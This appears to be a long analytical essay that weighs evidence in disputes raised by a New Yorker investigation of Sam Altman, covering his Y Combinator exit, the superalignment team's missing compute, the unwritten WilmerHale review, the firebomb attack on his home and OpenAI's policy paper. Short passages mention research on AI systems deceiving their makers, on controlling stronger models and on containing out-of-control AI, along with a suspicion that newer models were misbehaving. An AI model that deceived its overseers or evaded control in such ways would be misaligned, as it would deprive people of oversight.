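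Altman told some partners that he would resign as president of Y Combinator and become chairman. In May 2019, a Y Combinator blog post announced a new president and included a note that Altman was becoming chairman. A few months later, the note had changed to say that he had stepped away from any formal position, and it was later removed. A filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission still listed him as chairman in 2021, which Altman says he learned only much later. The edits show that his exit was untidy, but not why he left.

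Altman and the reporters disagree about why he left Y Combinator. Altman has maintained in public and in depositions that he was never fired, and he told the reporters that he did not resist leaving. According to Farrow and Marantz, Graham has been unambiguous in private that the partners' mistrust was the cause, and he once told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time." Citing several founders and partners and material from the period, they conclude that the parting was not entirely mutual. Graham also told them in a statement that the founders had no legal power to fire anyone and could only apply moral pressure.

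After publication, Graham denied on X that he and Livingston had "removed" Altman because partners distrusted him. He said he kept repeating this because false accounts of his own actions annoyed him, not because he wanted to defend Altman. He linked to a 2024 post, according to which OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, and Livingston told Altman that if he meant to work on OpenAI full-time, Y Combinator should find someone else. Altman agreed. Graham wrote that he and Livingston would have been just as content if Altman had found another chief executive for OpenAI and stayed at Y Combinator.

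Graham also explained the remark about lying. He remembered a partner telling him, after Altman had resigned, that the partner and some others had been unhappy with how Altman ran the firm. Graham replied that Altman had told the founders the opposite, so he must have been "either out of touch or lying to us". He added that every president of Y Combinator, including Altman's successor, tends to say the partners are happy, because saying otherwise would mean admitting to doing a bad job.

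The article's account and Graham's overlap more than his annoyance suggests. In both, the founders press Altman to give something up, and someone who wanted to keep two jobs might well resist having to choose. Zvi Mowshowitz went further, writing on thezvi that Graham had misdescribed the article's account and failed to contradict it. That is too generous to the article, because Farrow and Marantz report that mistrust was the reason and Graham denies it. The accounts also seem to differ on timing. In the article, partners complained to Graham before Altman left, while Graham describes a partner telling him of their unhappiness afterwards, though he does not quite say that this was the first he had heard of it. A 2018 message in which partners complained to him would settle whether he had heard earlier.

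Gruber thought the article had represented Graham's 2024 statement fairly. He read Graham's new posts as establishing only that nobody forced Altman out and that Altman could have stayed by giving up the other job. Graham never writes in them that Altman is honest, an omission Gruber found conspicuous because such a statement from Graham would carry great weight. But the omission is weak evidence, since Graham was correcting a claim about his own conduct and had no duty to vouch for Altman's character.

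Gruber returned to the subject in May, complaining that Farrow and Marantz had quoted Graham several times on Altman's trustworthiness without telling readers that Y Combinator owns part of OpenAI. A Y Combinator offshoot called YC Research put early money into OpenAI in 2016, while Altman ran Y Combinator. Gary Marcus had pointed out in December 2023 that Altman's claim to have no equity in OpenAI was "only half the truth", because Altman owned a stake in Y Combinator. Marcus guessed that this indirect holding might be worth tens of millions of dollars. Someone who knows several OpenAI investors told Gruber that Y Combinator's stake was about 0.6%, which would be worth a little over $5 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion.

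The figure comes from one unnamed person. Gruber also writes that Graham personally has billions at stake, but that does not follow, because the $5 billion belongs to Y Combinator and Gruber does not give Graham's share of it. Gruber argues that readers should have known about the money, not that it makes Graham's opinion worthless, and his argument would hold for a much smaller sum. Readers would have had reason to discount Graham's public denials somewhat, because he gains if investors trust OpenAI's chief executive. But that interest would not have given him a motive to call Altman a liar in private.

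It is fairly safe to conclude that some partners were unhappy with Altman and that the founders made him choose. Graham publicly denies that distrust was the reason, but several of his colleagues say he told them it was.

### The superalignment team's computing power

In early 2023 Altman had talked about endowing a prize for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but by that spring he preferred an in-house team. OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, with Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Farrow and Marantz write that this computing power was potentially worth more than $1 billion. Leike told them that the announcement was "a pretty effective retention tool".

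Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the reporters that it really had between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that earned money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike took the matter to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. (Murati has since become a witness against Altman herself: Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reported her sworn testimony that he gave her false information about a safety review.)

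If both percentages refer to the same total, the team received between a twentieth and a tenth of what OpenAI had promised. For a pledge worth exactly $1 billion, that would be $50 million to $100 million of computing.

The pledge and the four people's estimate may refer to different totals. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and it kept buying more. If its total had doubled by the time of the estimate, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one, or a fifth of what it promised.

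The schedule is unclear too. Kahn (2024) reported the broken promise in Fortune two years before the article, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and quoted a source who said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If it meant 5% a year, the team got 20 to 40% of its first year's share. If most of it was due in the fourth year, OpenAI was on schedule when it dissolved the team after ten months. But OpenAI could only have kept that version of the promise by keeping the team until the fourth year, and Murati reportedly told Leike that the pledge was unrealistic, not that he was asking too early.

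Kahn's sources, about six people, all said the team never came close to 20%. It drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. Altman was therefore not solely responsible, although he was chief executive and the company had made the promise in public. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

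Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after Altman's 2023 dismissal, when Sutskever stopped coming to work and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its allocation. Another said the problem had existed from the start. If that source is right, OpenAI was already falling short of its promise before Sutskever voted against Altman, and the refusals were not a punishment for that vote.

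Kahn's six sources and the article's four may include some of the same people, since the whole team numbered only about 25. Nearly all spoke anonymously. Kahn's sources said they feared for their jobs or their vested equity. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that provision, that it embarrassed him, and that OpenAI had never used it. Leike spoke under his own name, writing when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

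OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and its denial to Farrow and Marantz addressed who received which chips. The shortfall is well supported, but its exact size depends on which figures one divides to calculate it. OpenAI could settle the dispute by publishing its usage records.

### Whether OpenAI still works on existential safety

Farrow and Marantz used "existential safety" for work on the kind of danger that Altman once said could mean "lights-out for all of us". The OpenAI representative told them this was "not, like, a thing", which could mean that nobody at OpenAI uses the phrase or that nobody does the work. Altman did not clear this up. He insisted that safety remained a priority, but when the reporters pressed him for specifics, he offered "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", and he said that his "vibes" do not match much of traditional AI safety. Mowshowitz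 noted that OpenAI has also stopped mentioning safety among its most significant activities on its IRS form.

The researcher known as roon responded to the second reading of the remark. If his account of a large alignment programme is accurate, people at OpenAI do study the warning signs of an AI system deceiving its makers, whatever they call the subject. He added that anyone who rejects the premise of this work would also have rejected the original superalignment team's work.

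Mowshowitz more or less agreed with that last point, but it did not reassure him. He had never thought the superalignment plan would work for controlling AI smarter than people, and he wrote that he could accept it if the plan was "always fake in that sense". He also thinks OpenAI spends less on alignment than would be wise even for purely commercial reasons. He accepts roon's facts, but they disagree about whether methods for supervising today's models will carry over to systems that can outthink their supervisors, which can't be settled by looking at OpenAI's organisation chart or budget.

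Roon gave no figure for the alignment programme's compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare it with the 20% the company once promised.

Two OpenAI teams ended when their leaders left, which fits roon's other claim, that teams dissolve because of people and not because of their function. OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's and Leike's resignations, and reassigned its members. In October it broke up the AGI Readiness team as its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving. That team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, and Fortune (2024) reported that its staff went to other teams.

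But not all the leaders left for personal reasons. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Farrow said on The Verge that Leike, before resigning, had told the board in writing that the company was going off the rails on its safety mission. Leike had also clashed with Altman over a proposed chip venture, for which Altman hoped to raise trillions of dollars. Many employees first learned of it from the Wall Street Journal in February 2024. When Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", Leike messaged him, urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved it.

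Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024, a month before Leike, said that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within months. The safety researchers gone by August included the co-founder John Schulman, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. Some of them surely had ordinary reasons, such as a better offer. Sources also told Fortune that staff got nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. Roon may be right that the people involved explain the dissolutions, but several of them left because of how OpenAI treated safety work.

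The record since the article is mixed. In summer 2026 Altman said, again without giving a figure, that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to new systems for monitoring its models. The company also paused its largest training runs of one kind until it had better safeguards. Mowshowitz, who discussed both steps on thezvi, suspects that newer models were misbehaving too visibly for OpenAI to ignore. If so, OpenAI was responding to the models' behavior rather than to The New Yorker.

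That autumn OpenAI fired some of its safety staff. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. Outsiders similarly can't verify roon's defence, though he may be describing his team accurately.

### The review without a written report

The directors who fired Altman in 2023 agreed to give up their seats only if there was an outside investigation. That December, a special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale, a law firm that had investigated the collapses of Enron and WorldCom and produced reports hundreds of pages long. Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, who had both joined the board when Altman returned, oversaw the investigation. Farrow told The Verge that Altman had helped to install them.

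In March 2024 OpenAI published about 800 words on a review by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI said the firm had examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to his dismissal. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.

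This is narrower than an acquittal, though Altman's supporters could take it as one. The list of groups to whom OpenAI might have made misleading statements omits the directors, who were the people who said Altman had misled them. WilmerHale even concluded that the directors' public statement that he was not consistently candid accurately recounted their reasons. Fortune (2024) pointed out at the time that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

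The scope of the review is also disputed. In Mowshowitz's summary of the article, the investigators looked only for specific possible crimes and a way to clear Altman. OpenAI's announcement describes a broader review, which included the management and governance issues that the old board had raised and others that WilmerHale identified. A full report would show which description is right, but Farrow and Marantz established that WilmerHale delivered its findings orally, so one may not exist. Many current and former employees told the reporters they were shocked by the lack of disclosure.

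The sharpest conflict is over who heard the findings. Altman told the reporters he believed all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the situation called this "an absolute, outright lie". Altman's claim appears untrue to Farrow, though he allowed that Altman might have been misinformed.

OpenAI's announcement gives Altman little support on this point. It describes several WilmerHale briefings to the special committee and presents the committee as knowing the findings and then making a recommendation to the full board. It mentions no briefing for anyone else, though a short announcement would not necessarily list every briefing. Three new directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, joined the board the same day and may have heard the findings later.

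One anonymous source is weak evidence that a man lied, particularly when he had said only what he believed, since his statement could be false without being a lie. The statement is unusually easy to check because each of the later directors knows whether anyone briefed them. Some board members told the reporters that doubts about the integrity of the review could create "a need for another investigation", which suggests that they did not consider the matter closed.

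Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders demand to inspect a company's records. Farrow expects that if OpenAI goes public, its shareholders could use this law to ask for the documents behind the review. They could obtain only what someone had written down, so the decision to keep the findings oral, whatever the reason for it, limits what later investors could learn.

### How Holden Karnofsky voted

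The last of these disputes dates from OpenAI's conversion to a capped-profit company. Holden Karnofsky, then a director and the brother-in-law of Dario Amodei, objected that the new structure severely undervalued the nonprofit. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, according to the article. Notes from the time show that he voted against it. A lawyer for the board then reportedly warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the structure was legitimate, and the official record lists him as abstaining. Farrow and Marantz write that this was apparently done without his consent and call it a potential falsification of business records.

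OpenAI denies the article's account of Karnofsky's vote. The company told the reporters that several employees recall him abstaining, and it gave them the meeting minutes, which list an abstention.

This is better evidence than OpenAI offered in most of the other disputes. Minutes are the formal record of what a board decided, and a court would normally start from them. They are not enough to settle this case, because the allegation is that someone entered the wrong vote. The employees' memories are separate evidence, but they concern one person's vote at a meeting years ago, and the employees work for the company under accusation. The notes supporting the allegation have the advantage of dating from the time, but the article's passage does not identify who took them. A note-taker close to Karnofsky might have written down his objection as a vote.

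The two versions are also partly compatible. Karnofsky could have said no, heard the lawyer's warning, and then accepted an abstention to avoid trouble. The notes would then be right about his first answer and the minutes about his last. The record would be false if he had not agreed to the change, but the article says only that he "apparently" had not. Boards usually approve the minutes of one meeting at the next, so it would help to know whether Karnofsky saw these minutes and didn't object.

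When Farrow discussed the episode on The Verge, he acknowledged that OpenAI disputed the facts. Mowshowitz was less careful. He put the passage under a heading that calls it securities fraud. That is a different and more serious charge than a false entry in the minutes, because it requires that someone deceived people buying or selling securities. He did report OpenAI's denial directly below.

Whether Karnofsky's vote was recorded as a no or an abstention may not have changed the outcome, because a majority can adopt a measure over either, but it would have changed what a regulator saw in the file. A recorded no from a director who thought the structure shortchanged the charity is a reason to ask what the charity was giving up, and the lawyer's reported remark shows that someone in the room understood this. There is good evidence that Karnofsky objected, but so far no proof that anyone falsified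 his vote.

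## Altman's reply after the attack on his home

Altman's main public reply to the article was a post on his blog on Friday 10 April, hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home in San Francisco. In it, he suggested that the article might have put him in more danger. The information police and prosecutors have since made public about the suspect suggests a different motive, a fear that AI will drive humanity to extinction, and none of it connects him to The New Yorker.

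### The attack and the criminal case

The federal charges rest on an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), which puts the attack at about 3:37 a.m., a few minutes before the 3:45 that Altman gave. According to the affidavit, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit firebomb at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. At about 5 a.m. Moreno-Gama reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document about AI.

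Altman published his post that afternoon. On the morning of Sunday 12 April, police responded to reports of possible shots near his home and arrested two people, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend*. Some outlets, including Fortune, called this a second attack on the house. Fortune's *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described two attacks in three days. But the authorities attributed only the firebomb to hatred of AI, and OpenAI called the shooting unrelated, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*.

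Moreno-Gama faces both state and federal prosecution. The San Francisco District Attorney's *TEXAS MAN CHARGED WITH TWO COUNTS OF ATTEMPTED MURDER* (2026) lists all the state charges, which include two counts of attempted murder, arson, attempted arson and several explosives offences. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) gives the penalties for the two federal charges: five to 20 years in prison for trying to destroy property with explosives, and up to ten for possessing an unregistered firearm, which legally includes a firebomb.

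He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, attributed his actions to a mental health crisis, not "any desire to harm" (Newsday, 2026). The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, had already rejected that explanation. According to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, she saw no evidence of mental illness and thought he understood what he believed his mission to be. At a bail hearing later in May, Ward said the defendant had sought treatment for problems including psychosis and had been seeing a psychiatrist since February. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that he might be seriously ill but kept him in custody to protect the public.

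On 8 July the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that qualifies him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment. His lawyers were not asking for it at that point, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors have to show they have enough evidence for a trial.

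### Whether the article played any part

The best evidence of motive is the document police took from Moreno-Gama. He apparently emailed a version of it to people at his former college that day. In the first part, titled "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that someone who calls on others to kill must "lead by example". He also listed the names and addresses of people who appear to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second part is about "our impending extinction" and the risk AI poses to humanity. The third is a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

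Villalobos quoted nothing from the document about Altman's honesty, the 2023 dismissal or The New Yorker. That omission proves little, because an affidavit of this kind contains only enough to justify an arrest, and Villalobos wrote that it leaves out other known facts. The dates are more informative. The article had been online for less than four days when Moreno-Gama allegedly threw the bomb, but the prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, said at the bail hearing that he "planned for weeks" to rent a car, get a gun and ammunition, drive to California and find Altman, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*.

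Police records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle also suggest that Moreno-Gama left Houston before the article was published. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises the records, which show that he checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April, the day the article appeared. If he drove, as Trevisan said, the trip would have taken more than a day. He spent the night of 8 April in Redding, in northern California, for reasons the authorities have not explained, and returned to the hotel the next day. Police were also looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned the hotel to ask for a late checkout for him.

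The suspect had been writing about AI for some time before the attack. Queenie Wong of the Los Angeles Times reported that the Chronicle had found a newsletter, apparently his, with posts under the title "AI Existential Risk". He had also contacted Stop AI, a protest group. According to Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026), Stop AI co-founder Valerie Sizemore said he asked on the group's chat server whether he could discuss violence against AI founders. The moderators told him that such posts would get him banned, and he never came back. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Stop AI and a separate group, Pause AI, condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

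The attacker could still have read the article during his days in California, and it could have strengthened a decision he had already made, but nobody has produced evidence that he read it. Altman knew none of this when he wrote his post, since The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* still described both the attacker and the reason as unknown. His guess was understandable so soon after someone had tried to burn his house, but it has not held up well.

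### What Altman wrote

Altman's post opens with a photograph of his husband and child, which he said he shared in the hope of deterring the next attacker. In the long extracts in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he mentions "an incendiary article about me a few days ago" without naming the magazine. He wrote that someone had told him the day before that the article came at a time of great anxiety about AI and made things more dangerous for him, and that he had brushed this aside. Now he was awake in the middle of the night and "pissed", and thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

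Altman implies that the article caused the attack but does not quite claim it. He attributes the warning to an unnamed acquaintance and says he was wrong to dismiss it. The Decoder reported that he believed the attack was tied to the article, and most people would have read the passage the same way. "Incendiary" is a common word for provocative writing, but in a post about a firebomb it also invites a comparison between the reporters and the man who threw the bomb.

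He also wrote that working towards prosperity for everyone is a moral obligation and that the world "deserves huge amounts of AI". He wrote that the "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" because society is going through perhaps the largest change in its history. He said the industry has to get safety right and governments will need new policies for a difficult economic transition. Marantz had observed that Altman sounds less alarmed about AI than he used to. The post only partly supports this. Altman calls the fear justified, but in these passages he attributes it to the size of the change rather than to the danger of extinction he once described.

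In the personal part of the reply, Altman said he was proud of having refused to give Elon Musk unilateral control of OpenAI, which he was thinking about because Musk's lawsuit was about to go to trial. He was not proud of being "conflict-averse", which he said had caused great pain for himself and the company, or of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board". He called himself a flawed person in an exceptionally complex situation, said he had made many other mistakes, and apologised to people he had hurt. He also said OpenAI had become a major platform and needed to operate more predictably than a start-up.

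This apology is the closest Altman came to answering the article, and in it he attributes his conduct to his temperament. An aversion to conflict could explain why he gave two colleagues the same job or told Microsoft and Amazon what each wanted to hear, but he had already offered that explanation to Farrow and Marantz. His sentence about the board is newer but vague. He does not say whether he misled anyone, or whether he behaved badly before his dismissal or in the days after it. By calling the episode a conflict, he also avoids the directors' complaint about his candour.

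In TheWrap's extracts and The Decoder's summary, Altman does not reply to any particular incident, including the claim about a Chinese AGI programme, the countries plan, the pact with Brockman and Sutskever, the Microsoft provision, the missed safety review in India, the superalignment team's computing power, and the law firm's unwritten findings. These omissions should not count as an admission. He had already answered many of these points for the article, and on the day of an attack he had more urgent concerns than rebutting a long investigation line by line. With a trial a few weeks away, he also had good reason not to detail who had said what at OpenAI.

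Altman does address the question of control raised in the article's headline. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things", a reference to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* that corrupts almost everyone who holds it. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes his clarification that the ring is the "totalizing philosophy" of being the one to control AGI, not AGI itself. His remedy is for nobody to have the ring. He wants companies to share the technology widely and democratic institutions to remain more powerful than companies. He wrote that OpenAI wants a voice, but not all the power.

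Altman's argument is a reasonable response to an article about whether people can trust him, because his honesty matters less if the democratic system really is in charge. But sharing a technology does not mean sharing control of it. More than a billion people can use ChatGPT, but they have no say in what OpenAI trains next or when it releases it. Democratic government, Altman's other safeguard, would give them a say, but it depends on laws that mostly do not exist yet and that OpenAI has often lobbied against. On 26 April, Altman returned to the subject in *Our principles*, a statement on OpenAI's website, and wrote that a good outcome is not guaranteed and that power in the future may lie with a few (Altman, 2026).

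Altman ended his reply by welcoming "good-faith criticism and debate" and asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" so that there would be fewer explosions in fewer homes, "figuratively and literally". He did not explain which criticism he considered a figurative explosion, but the remark followed his passage on the article and could easily refer to it.

### The retracted word and OpenAI's silence

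An editor at the AI newsletter Transformer objected on X that Altman had implied a critical article was responsible for the attack. Altman replied that he regretted his wording, Wong reported that weekend in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home*. According to The Decoder, he called "incendiary" a "bad word choice" after a "tough day".

Altman withdrew the adjective quickly and without much argument, which is to his credit, but he did not clearly withdraw the idea behind it. He let stand his remark about the power of words and narratives, and the acquaintance's warning that the article had made him less safe. He could have added that he had no evidence the attacker had read the article. The Decoder also argued against blaming the reporters, pointing out that many of the article's most damaging details, including the remark about his "vibes", came from Altman's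 own conversations with them.

OpenAI answered individual claims while Farrow and Marantz were preparing the article, and after the attack it confirmed what had happened. Neither the company nor its board appears to have issued a statement on the article as a whole. OpenAI did not immediately respond when the Los Angeles Times asked for comment on the Saturday. The board's silence is more notable than the company's because the directors have the formal power to decide whether Altman's honesty is a problem. They may have had confidence in him and seen nothing to add, or lawyers may have advised them to say nothing before the trial.

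Senior executives did talk about the public mood. Chris Lehane told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reported that he criticised both people who promise a life of leisure and "doomers" with a dark view of humanity, and said the industry had to explain better why AI would be good for people. He was talking about predictions of disaster, not about The New Yorker. At about the same time, Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, wrote to staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear", according to Platformer, an awkward charge because Altman had just called the fear justified.

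### Whether criticism endangers its subject

Altman had grounds to worry about hostile rhetoric, even if he picked the wrong example. A few days before the firebomb, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Some people on Instagram and TikTok cheered the attack on Altman. A widely discussed article about one man's character could in principle turn a general fear of AI into hatred of him. But Moreno-Gama's list of names included executives and investors at several companies, which suggests that his hostility was broader.

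Casey Newton of Platformer condemned the violence and then asked who had inflamed the debate. He quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recalled that in 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a public warning about extinction. Musk had spoken of "summoning the demon" as early as 2014. Newton thought an appeal for calm was unconvincing after a decade of such warnings. He also could not see what calming down would involve, because the executives still expect very powerful AI within a few years and the public has begun to believe them. He pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign that the warnings had been honest.

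Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argues convincingly that there was an inconsistency. He shows less about the attack, and does not claim to show more. Executives who warned of extinction usually also argued for careful development or government action, and nobody has shown that Moreno-Gama got his ideas from them. But the comparison does show that Altman's complaint was incomplete, because he objected to words about himself, while the suspect wrote mainly about the end of humanity, a subject on which Altman had made some of the best-known statements.

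The technology writer and investor Om Malik also blames the executives, but for nearly the opposite reason. *Eat your words* (Malik, 2026) argues that companies exaggerate the danger because enormous stakes attract enormous investment, and that without the apocalyptic language AI would be a very good software product worth far less. Malik draws on Kyle Chayka, who sees a self-serving paradox in AI companies describing their technology as so dangerous that the public has to trust the few firms building it. Chayka writes for The New Yorker, the magazine Altman had complained about, so he is not a neutral judge of that complaint. Newton and Malik would give Altman different advice. If the warnings are sincere and roughly correct, as Newton thinks, toning them down would mislead people, but if they are salesmanship, as Malik argues, the companies should stop making them.

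Others blamed people who warn about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, read the suspect's chat posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had radicalised him over a long period. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack the "logical outcome" of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Weiss-Blatt's claim about influence fits the document police found. Krishnan's claim is stronger and much less plausible, because a great many people have accepted the book's argument without attacking anyone. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of extinction seriously himself, wrote in the thezvi post *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence is immoral and ineffective, and that nothing hurts a cause more.

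In his newsletter piece *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) helps sort out these accusations by separating responsibility from influence. He holds that writers are not morally responsible for a crime they neither endorsed nor meant to encourage, and that making them legally responsible would threaten liberal democracy. It is still fair to ask whether a kind of speech makes violence more likely, because conscientious people can then choose words that do the same good at a lower risk. The answer can also help others decide which lawful speech deserves condemnation.

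Wright then applied this to Silicon Valley. He suspected that some people who fear AI become desperate because the rich and powerful seem to block any serious discussion of regulating it. His examples were Greg Brockman's $50 million donation to a super PAC that opposes AI regulation, and an investor with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic who argued on a popular podcast that the industry needs little oversight. He also cited the article as a reason not to assume that every AI chief executive will be careful. He saw no reason to attribute the attack more to Yudkowsky's arguments than to this desperation.

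The published evidence includes a reason for the attack. Moreno-Gama mentioned extinction in a title, and the passages prosecutors have quoted don't mention lobbying or political donations. His list included investors, which fits Wright's theory but also fits a plan to attack anyone who pays for AI. Wright was openly speculating about a stranger who may have been psychotic, and a person in that state can take encouragement from almost any text.

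The article does fairly well by Wright's own test. Farrow and Marantz did not call for illegal action against Altman, and they printed his answers. They could have left out a line such as the board member's remark about sociopathy without losing documentary evidence, and a cautious editor might have cut it. The rest of the article could not have been made much safer without dropping its subject, because an investigation of one man's honesty has to name him.

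## The policy proposal OpenAI published on the same day

OpenAI released a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First", on 6 April, the day the article appeared. It covers the changes to taxes, welfare, work and AI safety that OpenAI thinks the United States will need as AI approaches superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest people even when they use AI. Altman compared the ideas to the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the article, but many readers judged the paper in light of the question the article raised about Altman's honesty.

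### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a newsletter sent out that day, lists eleven ideas about the economy and nine about safety. OpenAI calls them "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to change or choose among them.

Several of the economic ideas concern working life. Employers would use the money they save with AI to offer better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours, which OpenAI calls "efficiency dividends". The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reported that OpenAI suggests trials of a 32-hour week. Healthcare, pensions and training would follow workers from job to job, and workers would have a formal say in how their employer uses AI. Unemployment insurance and food assistance would first have to work properly at scale. Extra cash, training and wage insurance would then start automatically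 whenever disruption from AI passed a set threshold.

The "right to AI" would treat affordable access and training as essential infrastructure. OpenAI had argued for it in August 2025 in a Semafor opinion piece, *To get AI right, it should be a right*, which compared AI to electricity and clean water. The right would not include unrestricted use of the most advanced systems. It would bring OpenAI many new customers, as would another proposal, to expand the electricity grid quickly through partnerships between government and business.

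In the safety half, OpenAI wants companies to tell the authorities about failures, misuse and near misses. Governments and companies would prepare "containment playbooks", joint plans for limiting the harm from an AI system that is dangerous or out of control. The law would restrict how governments may use AI, and an international network of institutes would share information about risks. OpenAI also recommends that AI companies adopt a form of governance that makes them accountable to the public interest and protects them from capture by insiders. It suggests the public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI had taken six months earlier.

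The wealth fund attracted the most attention. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a national fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no shares. The fund would buy diversified long-term assets and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The Decoder reported that the assets would include both AI companies and the broader economy. A similar fund in Alaska receives a legally defined share of the state's oil revenue, but OpenAI does not say where its fund's money would come from, how large the fund would be or who would run it. Politicians and AI companies are to "work together to determine how best to seed the Fund". This leaves open the most important question, which is whether AI companies would help pay for the fund by giving it shares or would receive public money for them.

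OpenAI proposes new taxes because it expects AI to shift income from wages to profits and capital gains, which would reduce the revenue that supports programmes such as Social Security. The options are higher taxes on the capital gains of the richest people, on corporate income and on "sustained AI-driven returns", and possibly a tax related to automated labour. Firms that kept and retrained workers would get tax credits modelled on those for research spending. The paper gives no rates, dates or estimate of what OpenAI would owe. Taxing AI-driven returns would also require deciding which profits come from AI, which will be difficult once most large companies use it.

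OpenAI proposes starting with common audit standards and a network of independent auditors. Governments would then prepare for a time when "a narrow set of highly capable models" that threaten national security must pass audits before and after release. Few companies build such models, so this is one of the ideas that would restrict OpenAI more than most businesses. But the requirement would not apply immediately, and OpenAI does not explain in its summary who would choose the models, who would pay the auditors or what would happen to a model that failed. Payment matters because an auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to be lenient.

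### Whether OpenAI chose the day because of the article

Critics were immediately suspicious of the timing. Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee, in a column republished by Advisor Perspectives, wrote that the paper "seemed timed to counteract these fears", meaning the safety fears the article had raised. Marcus thought it was meant to distract from OpenAI's finances. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* suggested that OpenAI wanted to appeal to the party that looked likely to win the midterm elections. OpenAI could have had all three motives, but these writers inferred them from the paper's date and content, not from inside information.

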